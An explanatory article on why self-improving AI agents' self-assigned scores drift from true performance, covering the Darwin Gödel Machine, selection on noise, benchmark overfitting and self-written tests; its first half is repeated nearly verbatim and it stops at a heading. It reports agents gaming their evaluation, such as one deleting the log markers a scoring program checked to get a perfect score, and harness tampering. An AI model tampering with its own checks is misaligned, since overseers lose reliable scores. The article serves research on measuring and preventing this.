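# Self-improving systems that grade their own work: why their scores drift, and how to keep scoring outside the loop

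## What does it mean for a system to grade its own work?

A self-improving AI system makes lasting changes to itself and keeps the ones that appear to help. It usually consists of a large language model and a harness, the software that runs the model, gives it tools, scores its output and stores the results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems by which part changes. Some retrain the model, while others rewrite only the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around it, which is usually faster and easier to undo.

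A self-improving system needs some way to tell a good change from a bad one. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite raised its expected utility. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for practical systems. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s to revise its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user to interpret the output and prune unproductive rules by hand. Current systems mostly rely on a score. A score is a measurement and contains errors, so a system that picks its next version by score will partly select for errors that raise the score.

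### One turn of the loop

In an improvement loop, a system repeatedly proposes a change to itself, runs the changed version, scores it, and keeps or discards it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed example. The system starts from a single coding agent, which is a Python codebase wrapped around a frozen language model, with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each turn of the loop produces one new agent, and a run lasts 80 turns.

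A turn begins with the archive, which holds every working agent so far. The software draws a parent from it at random, with odds that favour high scorers and agents with few children. For an agent that solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, the weight in the draw is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.047. The second agent is about a tenth as likely to become the next parent, but its chance is never zero.

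Next, a separate model (OpenAI's o1) reads the parent's code, the log from a task the parent failed, the failed patch, and the benchmark's own tests for that task. It then proposes one general improvement, written as a bug report. The parent handles the report as an ordinary programming task, except that it edits its own code. Some of the resulting changes were sensible and rather mundane. One replaced the tool that overwrote whole files with a tool that swaps an exact piece of text. Another had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best.

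The loop now scores the edited copy, called the child, on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. In the main experiment this was SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. The child first gets 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it gets 50 more, and if it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it goes on to 200. Testing in stages saves money, since 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 and a whole run costs about $22,000.

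Finally, the software records the result. It adds a child to the archive, along with its score, if the child runs and can still edit a codebase, and it discards the rest. About half of the children on SWE-bench were added. This acceptance gate (the rule that decides whether a proposed change replaces the current version) is very permissive, since a low score alone doesn't exclude a child. The score matters at the next step, when the software draws parents. Suppose a lucky measurement raises an agent's score from 0.5 to 0.6. Its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.73, so it becomes a parent nearly 50% more often, even if it is no better.

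Over 80 turns, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. At least some of that gain is real, because the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a different coding benchmark where the starting agent solved 14.2%.

Several related systems change one piece of this design. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), one fixed agent writes all the others, so the agent doing the editing never improves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by the pooled success rate of all their descendants. HyperAgents (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Hyperagents*, 2026) makes the improvement procedure itself editable, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine has a hand-written diagnosis step. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator, meaning whatever turns outputs into a score, can evolve too.

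### How much of the scoring is within reach

"Grading its own work" covers four rather different arrangements, and they differ in how much of the evaluator the system can touch.

The mildest form of self-grading uses a fixed outside benchmark. A HyperAgents system may rewrite its prompts, tools, memory and method of improving itself, but it cannot edit the evaluator, the task data or the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues set these limits partly to prevent evaluation gaming. The system still uses the results to make its next proposal, so it can learn a good deal about a test it cannot change. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further, because its diagnosing model reads the benchmark's private tests. An agent could in principle have hard-coded the answers, but Zhang and colleagues manually checked logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

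In other setups, the benchmark comes from outside, but the agent can access the benchmark's scoring code or something that code depends on. The scoring program may be in the same folder as the agent, or it may read log files that the agent's software writes. The agent can then get a high score without solving the tasks. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent got a perfect score after deleting the log markers that the scoring code looked for.

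Many tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no answer key and no program that can mark them, so a language model often acts as judge. That judge may be the same model as the agent, or a program that shares code with it. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the coder and its code reviewer share one workspace, and in a run on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that both of them used. This overlap need not make the reviewer lenient, but it does make it harder to treat the reviewer's opinion as independent. Self-grading can be combined with outside checks. Iacob and colleagues also use human-labelled examples, and the coder still faces ordinary executable tests.

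In the most extreme case, the agent writes its own tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a model submits two files every round: a program that plays an Atari game and a set of tests for that program. If the program passes, it may have improved, but the tests may also have become easier, or the program and the tests may rest on the same mistaken assumption.

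### The evaluation gap

True performance is how well the system does the work people want from it, measured in a way it cannot see or influence. Write $S_t$ for the score that the loop uses in round $t$, and $P_t$ for true performance in the same round. The evaluation gap is the difference:

$$G_t = S_t - P_t$$

The subtraction works only if both numbers are on the same scale. Guo and colleagues call their version the verifier-deployment gap. Their agents' self-scores run from 0 to 1 while the true results are in game points, so they report the two side by side instead of subtracting. No one observes $P_t$ directly, either. People estimate it from tests withheld from the system, and the estimate has its own errors.

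Here is how the gap can behave over five rounds, with invented numbers (percentages of tasks solved):

| Round | Loop score | True performance | Evaluation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 2 | 48 | 43 | 5 |
| 3 | 55 | 46 | 9 |
| 4 | 61 | 45 | 16 |
| 5 | 66 | 42 | 24 |

Only the loop-score column is available to the loop, and it rises every round. On that evidence round 5 is the version to keep. The best version was actually round 3. The gap was already growing in rounds 2 and 3, when the system was still getting better, so a widening gap does not by itself mean that the system is getting worse. Taking the change from one round to the next gives the condition:

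$$\Delta P = \Delta S - \Delta G$$

True performance falls exactly when the gap between the score and true performance grows by more than the score does. Between rounds 3 and 4, the score rose by 6 points and the gap grew by 7, so true performance fell by 1 point.

For an acceptance gate, this change matters more than the size of the gap. An evaluator that overrates every version by 20 points will still rank them correctly. But *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) describes how an evaluator that is accurate across versions overall can still choose the wrong replacement. In one of its examples, a car's lane change alters how nearby cars move. A new driving policy therefore changes the traffic it has to handle, and an update that looked better before deployment can turn out worse afterward. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) likewise note in their survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the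 Era of Large Models*, that acceptance scores can rise while externally judged correctness falls.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a small real example. During its Polyglot run, the loop scored agents on a subset of the benchmark, and the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full benchmark, which consists largely of tasks the search had not used, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. If we take the full benchmark as the estimate of true performance, the gap between the loop's score and true performance grew from about zero to 7.3 points, and a little over two thirds of the apparent gain was real. I would not rely much on the exact figure.

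## What does it mean for a system to grade its own work?

A self-improving AI system makes lasting changes to itself and keeps the ones that appear to help. Such a system usually consists of a large language model and a harness, the software that runs the model, gives it tools, scores its output and stores the results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by which part changes. Some systems retrain the model, while others keep the model fixed and rewrite the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around it, which is usually faster and easier to undo.

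Either way, something has to tell a good change from a bad one. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite raised its expected utility. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for practical systems. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s to revise its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user to interpret the output and prune unproductive rules by hand. Current systems mostly rely on a score. A score is a measurement, so it contains errors, and a system that picks its next version by score will partly select for errors that raise the score.

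### One turn of the loop

In an improvement loop, a system repeatedly proposes a change to itself, runs the changed version, scores it, and keeps or discards it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) documents one example in detail. The system starts from a single coding agent, which is a Python codebase wrapped around a frozen language model. The agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each turn of the loop produces one new agent, and a run lasts 80 turns.

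A turn begins with the archive, which holds every working agent so far. The software draws a parent from it at random, with odds that favour high scorers and agents with few children. For an agent that solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, the weight in the draw is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and about 0.047 if it solves a fifth of them. The weaker agent is therefore roughly ten times less likely to become the next parent, but its chance is never zero.

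A separate model (OpenAI's o1) then proposes a change. It reads the parent's code, the log from a task the parent failed, the failed patch, and the benchmark's own tests for that task, then writes one general improvement in the form of a bug report. The parent handles the report as an ordinary programming job, except that it edits its own code. Some of the resulting changes were sensible and rather mundane. One replaced the tool that overwrote whole files with a tool that swaps an exact piece of text, and another had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best.

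The edited copy is called the child, and the loop scores it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of marking them. In the main experiment this was SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. The child first gets 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it gets 50 more, and if it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it goes on to 200. The stages are there to save money, since 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 and a whole run costs about $22,000.

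Finally, the software adds the child to the archive with its score if the child runs and can still edit a codebase, and discards it otherwise. About half of the children on SWE-bench were kept. This acceptance gate (the rule that decides whether a proposed change replaces the current version) is very permissive, because a low score alone keeps no working agent out. The score instead affects how likely an agent is to be drawn as a parent in the next step. If a lucky measurement raises an agent's score from 0.5 to 0.6, its weight in the draw rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and its odds of becoming a parent rise by almost half, whether or not the agent is any better.

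Over 80 turns, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. At least some of that gain is real, because the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a different coding benchmark, while the starting agent solved 14.2%.

Several related systems change one piece of this design. ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) has one fixed agent write all the others, so the agent doing the editing never improves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by the pooled success rate of their whole line of descendants. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can edit its own improvement procedure, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine has a hand-written diagnosis step. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the evaluator (whatever turns outputs into a score) evolve too.

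### How much of the scoring is within reach

"Grading its own work" covers four rather different arrangements, and they differ in how much of the evaluator the system can touch.

The mildest form of self-grading uses a fixed outside benchmark. A HyperAgents system may rewrite its prompts, tools, memory and method of improving itself, but not the evaluator, the task data or the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues give preventing evaluation gaming as one reason for this restriction. The system's results still inform its next proposal, so it can learn a good deal about a test it cannot change. The Darwin Gödel Machine reveals more of the test, because its diagnosing model reads the benchmark's private tests. An agent could in principle have hard-coded the answers, but Zhang and colleagues checked logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

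In other setups, the benchmark comes from outside, but the agent can access its code or something that code depends on. The scoring program may sit in the same folder as the agent or read log files that the agent's own software writes. The agent can then get a high score without solving the tasks. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent got a perfect score after deleting the log markers that the scoring code looked for.

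For many tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, no program can mark the work the way a test suite marks code, so a language model often acts as judge. The judge may be the same model as the agent, or a program that shares code with it. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, the coder and its code reviewer share a workspace, and in a run on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that both of them used. This overlap makes the reviewer's verdict less independent, though not necessarily more lenient. A system can also combine self-grading with outside checks. Iacob and colleagues keep labelled examples as one such check, and the coder still faces ordinary executable tests.

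In the most extreme case, the agent writes its own tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a model submits two files every round: a program that plays an Atari game and a set of tests for that program. If the program passes, it may have improved, but the tests may also have become easier, or the program and the tests may share a mistaken assumption.

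### The evaluation gap

True performance is how well the system does the work people want from it, measured in a way it cannot see or influence. Write $S_t$ for the score that the loop uses in round $t$, and $P_t$ for true performance in the same round. The evaluation gap is the difference:

$$G_t = S_t - P_t$$

The subtraction only works if both numbers are on the same scale. Guo and colleagues call their version the verifier-deployment gap, and they report the two numbers side by side because their agents' self-scores run from 0 to 1 while the true results are in game points. No one observes $P_t$ directly, either. People estimate it from tests kept away from the system, and the estimate has its own errors.

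Over five rounds the gap might behave like this (the numbers are invented, and stand for percentages of tasks solved):

| Round | Loop score | True performance | Evaluation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 2 | 48 | 43 | 5 |
| 3 | 55 | 46 | 9 |
| 4 | 61 | 45 | 16 |
| 5 | 66 | 42 | 24 |

Only the loop-score column is available to the loop, and it rises every round. On that evidence round 5 is the version to keep. The best version was actually round 3. The gap was already growing in rounds 2 and 3, when the system was still getting better, so a widening gap does not by itself mean that the system is getting worse. Taking the change from one round to the next gives the condition:

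$$\Delta P = \Delta S - \Delta G$$

True performance falls exactly when the gap grows more than the score. Between rounds 3 and 4, the score rose 6 points and the gap grew 7, so true performance fell by 1 point.

For an acceptance gate, this change matters more than the size of the gap. An evaluator that overrates every version by 20 points will still rank them correctly. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) examines how an evaluator that is accurate across versions overall can still choose the wrong replacement. In one of its examples, a lane change alters how nearby cars move, so a new driving policy changes the traffic it has to handle, and an update that looked better before deployment can turn out worse afterward. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) likewise note in their survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, that acceptance scores can rise while externally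 judged correctness falls.

In a small real example, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored agents on a 50-task subset of the Polyglot benchmark during its search, and the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used, and the agents scored 14.2% and 30.7% respectively. If we take the full benchmark as the estimate of true performance, the gap between it and the loop's score grew from about zero to 7.3 points, and a little over two thirds of the apparent gain was real. The 7.3-point figure is imprecise, because it amounts to fewer than four of the 50 tasks.

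A score that stands in for what people actually want is a proxy. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law does not always hold strictly, since the Polyglot score was a target for 80 turns and still tracked most of the real gain. Reward hacking, a narrower idea from reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding its behaviour), means raising the proxy by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Guo and colleagues point out that earlier work on reward hacking assumes a fixed measure, whereas a self-improving agent may rewrite the measure as it goes.

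### Development, selection and reporting tests

Estimating the gap requires keeping some tests out of the loop, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of test. The system uses the results of a development test to decide what to change. A selection test determines which version survives or becomes a parent. A reporting test measures the finished version, and its results don't return to the loop.

HyperAgents uses separate sets of 100 papers for guiding edits, choosing parents and reporting results in a task where agents predict whether a conference accepted a paper. Its coding experiment is less strict. The same 60 tasks are used to guide edits and choose parents, and only the 165 reporting tasks are separate, so a change that happens to suit those 60 tasks is rewarded twice. Zhang and colleagues note that a separate reporting test stops the test itself from leaking, but doesn't stop the system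 from gaming the scores used in training, so it can only show the gap between training and reporting scores.

A hidden test used for selection, which decides what gets accepted, is easy to confuse with one used for reporting, which measures the result. Guo and colleagues keep a separate hidden set for each, because every accept-or-reject decision reveals a little information about the selection test. After enough rounds, the loop has been optimising against that test as well.

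### Three routes to a flattering score

A table like the one above can come about in three ways, and the numbers alone cannot distinguish them.

The most innocent of these is selection on noise. Language models answer partly at random, so the same agent can score 45% on one run and 50% on the next. A loop that makes eighty versions and keeps the top scorer will tend to keep one that was lucky as well as good. Repeated selection on the same tasks also favours changes that suit the quirks of those tasks. This leads to benchmark overfitting, where gains on one test set do not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. In both cases the evaluator works as its designers intended. Scoring the winner again on new tasks exposes the problem.

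A shifting evaluator gives the same work a different score in round 5 than in round 1. Someone may have replaced the judge model, or the system may have revised the marking criteria or written itself easier tests. Pu and colleagues warn that higher scores may then reflect a change in what the loop measures. Rescoring the round 1 version with the round 5 evaluator will reveal this change, but testing on fresh tasks will not if the new evaluator marks those too.

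Tampering is a change to how the harness produces, scores or records results that raises the score without better work. It is the only one of the three that resembles cheating, but the term does not imply intent. For example, an edit to a logging function might accidentally drop the entries for failed tasks. The score then rises, the loop favours the edited version, and its descendants inherit the edit. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) found tampering in real runs of several systems, often in the ancestry of the best-scoring agent.

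## Why does the best-scoring version look better than it is?

Selection on noise needs neither a shifting evaluator nor tampering, so it is the simplest cause to work through in numbers. Suppose a loop writes 50 variants of an agent and runs each of them on 100 tasks. None of the changes does anything, so every variant truly solves 50% of tasks of this kind. The scores will still differ, because each variant is lucky on some tasks and unlucky on others. The typical size of that luck is the standard error of the score:

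$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

The standard deviation of each score is 5 percentage points, so most variants will score between 45% and 55%. But the loop keeps the top scorer, and the highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The winner should therefore score about $50 + 2.25 \times 5 \approx 61\%$. On 100 fresh tasks it should score 50%, like all the others. Each of the 50 measurements was unbiased, but using them to choose a winner makes the winner's score biased upward.

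Writing more variants inflates the best score further, though slowly. The best of 4 scores about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 about 1.77. Using more tasks reduces the inflation. With 400 tasks, the standard error halves and the best of 50 scores about 56%.

### When some variants really are better

Now let true skill vary from variant to variant, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores now spread by $\sqrt{2^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.4$ points, and the winner shows about 62%. Its true skill is probably above average too, since better variants win more often. The expected value is

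$$E[\text{true skill} \mid \text{score}] = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(\text{score} - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average skill, $s$ is the standard deviation of true skill and $e$ is the standard error of a score. The fraction says how much of a variant's lead to believe, and statisticians call the correction shrinkage. Here it is $4/29$, or about 0.14. Of the winner's 12-point lead, a little under 2 points is real, and its true skill is about 52%. If true skill varied by 10 points instead of 2, the fraction would be 0.8 and most of the lead would be real. A score of 62% therefore means little until one knows how much the variants really differ.

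*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper about business decisions, gave this effect its name. Its simplest example has three options that are all worth zero, each measured with a standard error of 1. The best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, but it is still 0.54 when the options are one standard error apart, even though the option that is truly best is chosen 73% of the time. The paper originally gave 0.22 for this case, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54.

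The worked example treats the 50 errors as independent, which is too pessimistic when the candidates are closely related. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, split the error into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each. The shared part shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and only the individual part belongs in the shrinkage formula.

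A loop can also accept changes that do harm. Suppose a change lowers the true score by 5 points, and the loop measures its effect with a standard error of 5 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by an average of 7.6 points, so the loop logs a 5-point loss as an average gain of 2.6. Harmful changes are common. Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, and after the first round only 4 to 39% of the rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

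### From one lucky round to an overfitted benchmark

Some of the luck in a score comes from randomness in the model's answers. The rest comes from the choice of tasks. A benchmark of 100 tasks is only a sample, and a change may happen to suit those 100 better than it suits tasks in general. Rerunning the benchmark averages out the randomness in the answers but doesn't remove the luck that comes from the tasks.

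Each version also passes this fit on to the next. If a new line in the prompt happens to help on three of the benchmark's tasks, the next version starts with that line and the gains on those tasks. In a simplified loop with invented numbers, each change shifts true skill by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point, and fit to the benchmark's tasks by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. In every round the loop writes four changes and keeps the best-scoring one. The score then rises by about $1.03 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.3$ points per round, of which one fifth, or about 0.5 points, is real. After ten rounds the score is up 23 points, but true performance is up less than 5 and the rest is overfitting to the benchmark.

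Scores in real loops will not keep climbing at that rate, because a benchmark has a limited number of tasks to fit. A version with a lucky score is also harder to beat, which may slow the loop down. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, though their experiments could not isolate it.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in a study whose design they had fixed in advance. They ran loops for 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round, on three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Each loop used the same selection set throughout, and Hu and Tang tested the outcome on 600 other items. The final selection score exceeded accuracy on those 600 items by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In the 16-item loops on Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while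 accuracy on the 600 items fell by 0.6 points, a change well within the noise.

The problem is worse when the starting version is already good, because there is less real improvement to find. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used program that evolves prompts by having a model reflect on failures. These are average gains in percentage points with 16 selection items:

| System and starting point | Benchmark | Gain the loop reported | Gain on held-out items |
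|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, from a simple program | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, from a simple program | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, from its own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, from its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

Demanding stronger evidence before accepting a change can make the final result worse. On TREC, a standard significance test at the 5% level rejected so many good rewrites that the loops ended 7 to 12 points below loops that accepted anything with a higher score. Larger selection sets raised the real gain on TREC, from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smallest model, but not on GSM8K.

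The bias is easier to measure than to prevent. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average exaggeration and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many gains people want to measure. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. They studied only short instructions, and none of their tasks involved agents or code.

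The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 7.3 points lower on the full Polyglot benchmark than on its search tasks, a drop that looks unremarkable next to these figures. One standard error on 50 tasks is about 7 points, so picking the version with the highest noisy score could explain the whole drop.

### Do evolved harnesses work on new tasks?

If a loop has overfitted its benchmark, the harness it produces should lose its advantage on other tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. They started from a minimal harness with a single shell tool and gave a model up to five rounds to revise it using logs and test results. They used 45 tasks for the search and 10 to choose among the resulting harnesses, and kept the remaining 34 out of the loop.

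On those 34 tasks, the starting and evolved harnesses both solved 63.2% on average across three models. With the evolved harness, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

Earlier studies had searched for better harnesses on the same tasks they used to report scores, so Wang and colleagues ran that version too. Harness evolution raised the average from 67.6% to 69.7%. Five attempts with the original harness, using the tests to pick out a successful one, reached 82.0%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the 69.7% counts single attempts. If one success in five attempts is enough for both methods, harness evolution reaches 79.0%, which is still lower. Much of the apparent benefit of evolving a harness may come from trying five times.

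Wang and colleagues conclude that current methods are prone to severe overfitting, but their numbers also fit a milder interpretation. The gain on the search tasks was only about 2 points in the experiment that measured it, so there was little advantage to lose. One task out of 34 is worth about 3 points, and a real improvement of that size could easily be missed. The result still shows that a gain on the search tasks is poor evidence of a better harness.

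The gains were much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. When the agent could rewrite its harness while playing, its average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent adapted the harness to the game it was playing. The edits clearly helped with that game, but the experiment did not test whether they would help with another.

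*Self-Harness* (2026) reports that evolved harnesses improved on both the search tasks and a held-out set in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with one model rising from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld. But the acceptance gate seems to have checked both sets of tasks before promoting a change. If so, the held-out set helped select the changes, and the improvement in all nine combinations partly reflects the acceptance rule. Still, selection on noise is unlikely to explain a gain of 40 points.

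*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stream of tasks instead of a fixed split. An agent works through the tasks in batches. The software scores each batch before a second model, the evolver, reads what happened and updates the harness, so every task is new to the harness when it is scored. The average score includes early tasks, which the agent attempted before the harness had changed much, so it may understate how good the final harness is.

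The study paired six models as agents with several evolvers on SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks), the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas (500 tasks) and SkillsBench (86 tasks). Some gains on new tasks were large. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B rose from 20.7% to between 35.0% and 40.0%, depending on which of seven models wrote the updates, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 74.2% to between 75.2% and 77.8%. The choice of evolver made little difference, with at most 3.1 points between the best and the worst on any benchmark.

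Whether the agent could use the new material mattered more. On SkillsBench, where the updates are written procedures called skills, the weak model Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts and followed it in 14% of those. Opus 4.6 loaded one in 96% and followed it in 76%. A good harness update can produce no gain if the agent ignores it, so a flat result on new tasks does not by itself prove overfitting.

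The headline figures in this study also have a small optimizer's curse, because Lin and colleagues define a model's benefit as its largest gain across three evolvers. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified and scored 65.0%, 68.4% and 65.4% with the three evolvers, so its reported benefit is 2.4 points, while its average change is 0.3. Qwen3-235B has a reported benefit of 1.1 points on SkillsBench, where its average change is slightly below zero. On SWE-bench Verified, its reported benefit is 19.3 points and its average change is 17.9. Picking the best of three results can create a gain of 2 points, but probably not one of 18.

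The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, Opus 4.6 made modest gains on new tasks: 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and at most 5.8 points on any of the three benchmarks that Lin and colleagues used. The big improvements that Lin and colleagues found were in models that started with low scores but could follow instructions reasonably well.

### When the test leaves something out

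Fresh tasks expose selection on noise, but they don't help if the new test misses the same failures as the old one. Proposition 2 of *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise example that doesn't involve luck, overfitting or cheating. It concerns a benchmark with a time limit on each task. The true score counts every task the program eventually solves, while the bounded score counts only those it solves within the limit. The acceptance gate makes no errors by the bounded score, since it accepts an update exactly when that score rises.

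The construction has six tasks and a time limit of 10 seconds per task. The starting program solves all six, but takes 11 seconds on each, so its bounded score is zero. Each of three updates then makes one slow task fast and breaks another, so the final program solves three tasks within the limit and fails the other three.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
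|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update, even though each one makes the program worse. In general, with $2k$ tasks, version $i$ has a bounded score of $i$ and a true score of $2k - i$. After $k$ updates, the bounded score has risen from 0 to $k$, while the true score has fallen from $2k$ to $k$.

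The bounded score starts 6 points below the true score and ends equal to it, so the evaluation gap goes from −6 to 0. Someone who checked only the final version would find that the benchmark measured it exactly. They would have to compare it with the first version to see that the bounded score overstated the change by 6 points.

Raising the time limit to 12 seconds reveals the loss, because the slow answers then count and the four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3. A gate with that limit would have rejected the first update. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a short limit for everyday rounds and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. It is still unknown how fast the drift could grow if the system adapted to the schedule of longer checks.

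This is an existence proof using programs built for the purpose, so it does not show that real loops follow such a path, or how often they might. It does show that a long series of correctly verified improvements can fail to produce a better system. Time is only one example of what a test can omit. A benchmark that doesn't measure readability could reward changes that each make code slightly more likely to pass but much harder to maintain.

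### Earlier work on learned rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured this kind of decline in language models trained against a learned reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They needed far more preference labels than people could supply, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised answers against the proxies, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

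They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy prefers, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

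$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. With invented values of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at a reward of 2 when $d = 2$ and returns to zero at $d = 4$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

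Best-of-$n$ sampling is the same operation as picking the top scorer among 50 variants, yet the shrinkage formula never predicts a decline in true skill. With bell-curve errors of constant size, the winner's expected true skill is at least the average, however many candidates there are. A decline requires something else, such as mostly harmful proposals or a proxy whose errors grow as the answers move away from those it was trained on.

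Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found the same rise and fall in algorithms that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, but the best-of-$n$ formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Longer answers tend to win comparisons, but correcting for length did not solve the problem. They measured true quality by GPT-4's preference between answers, which is itself a proxy.

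The effect of more preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore cannot use their formulas to predict how many extra labels would postpone the peak. Nobody has fitted the formulas to agents that rewrite their own harness, either.

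## What happens when a system writes the tests that judge it?

The loops in the previous section could overfit a test but not rewrite it. Guo and colleagues studied Atari agents that wrote their own tests, and the agents' programs could score well on those tests while playing worse than a random player.

### Ten rounds of editing

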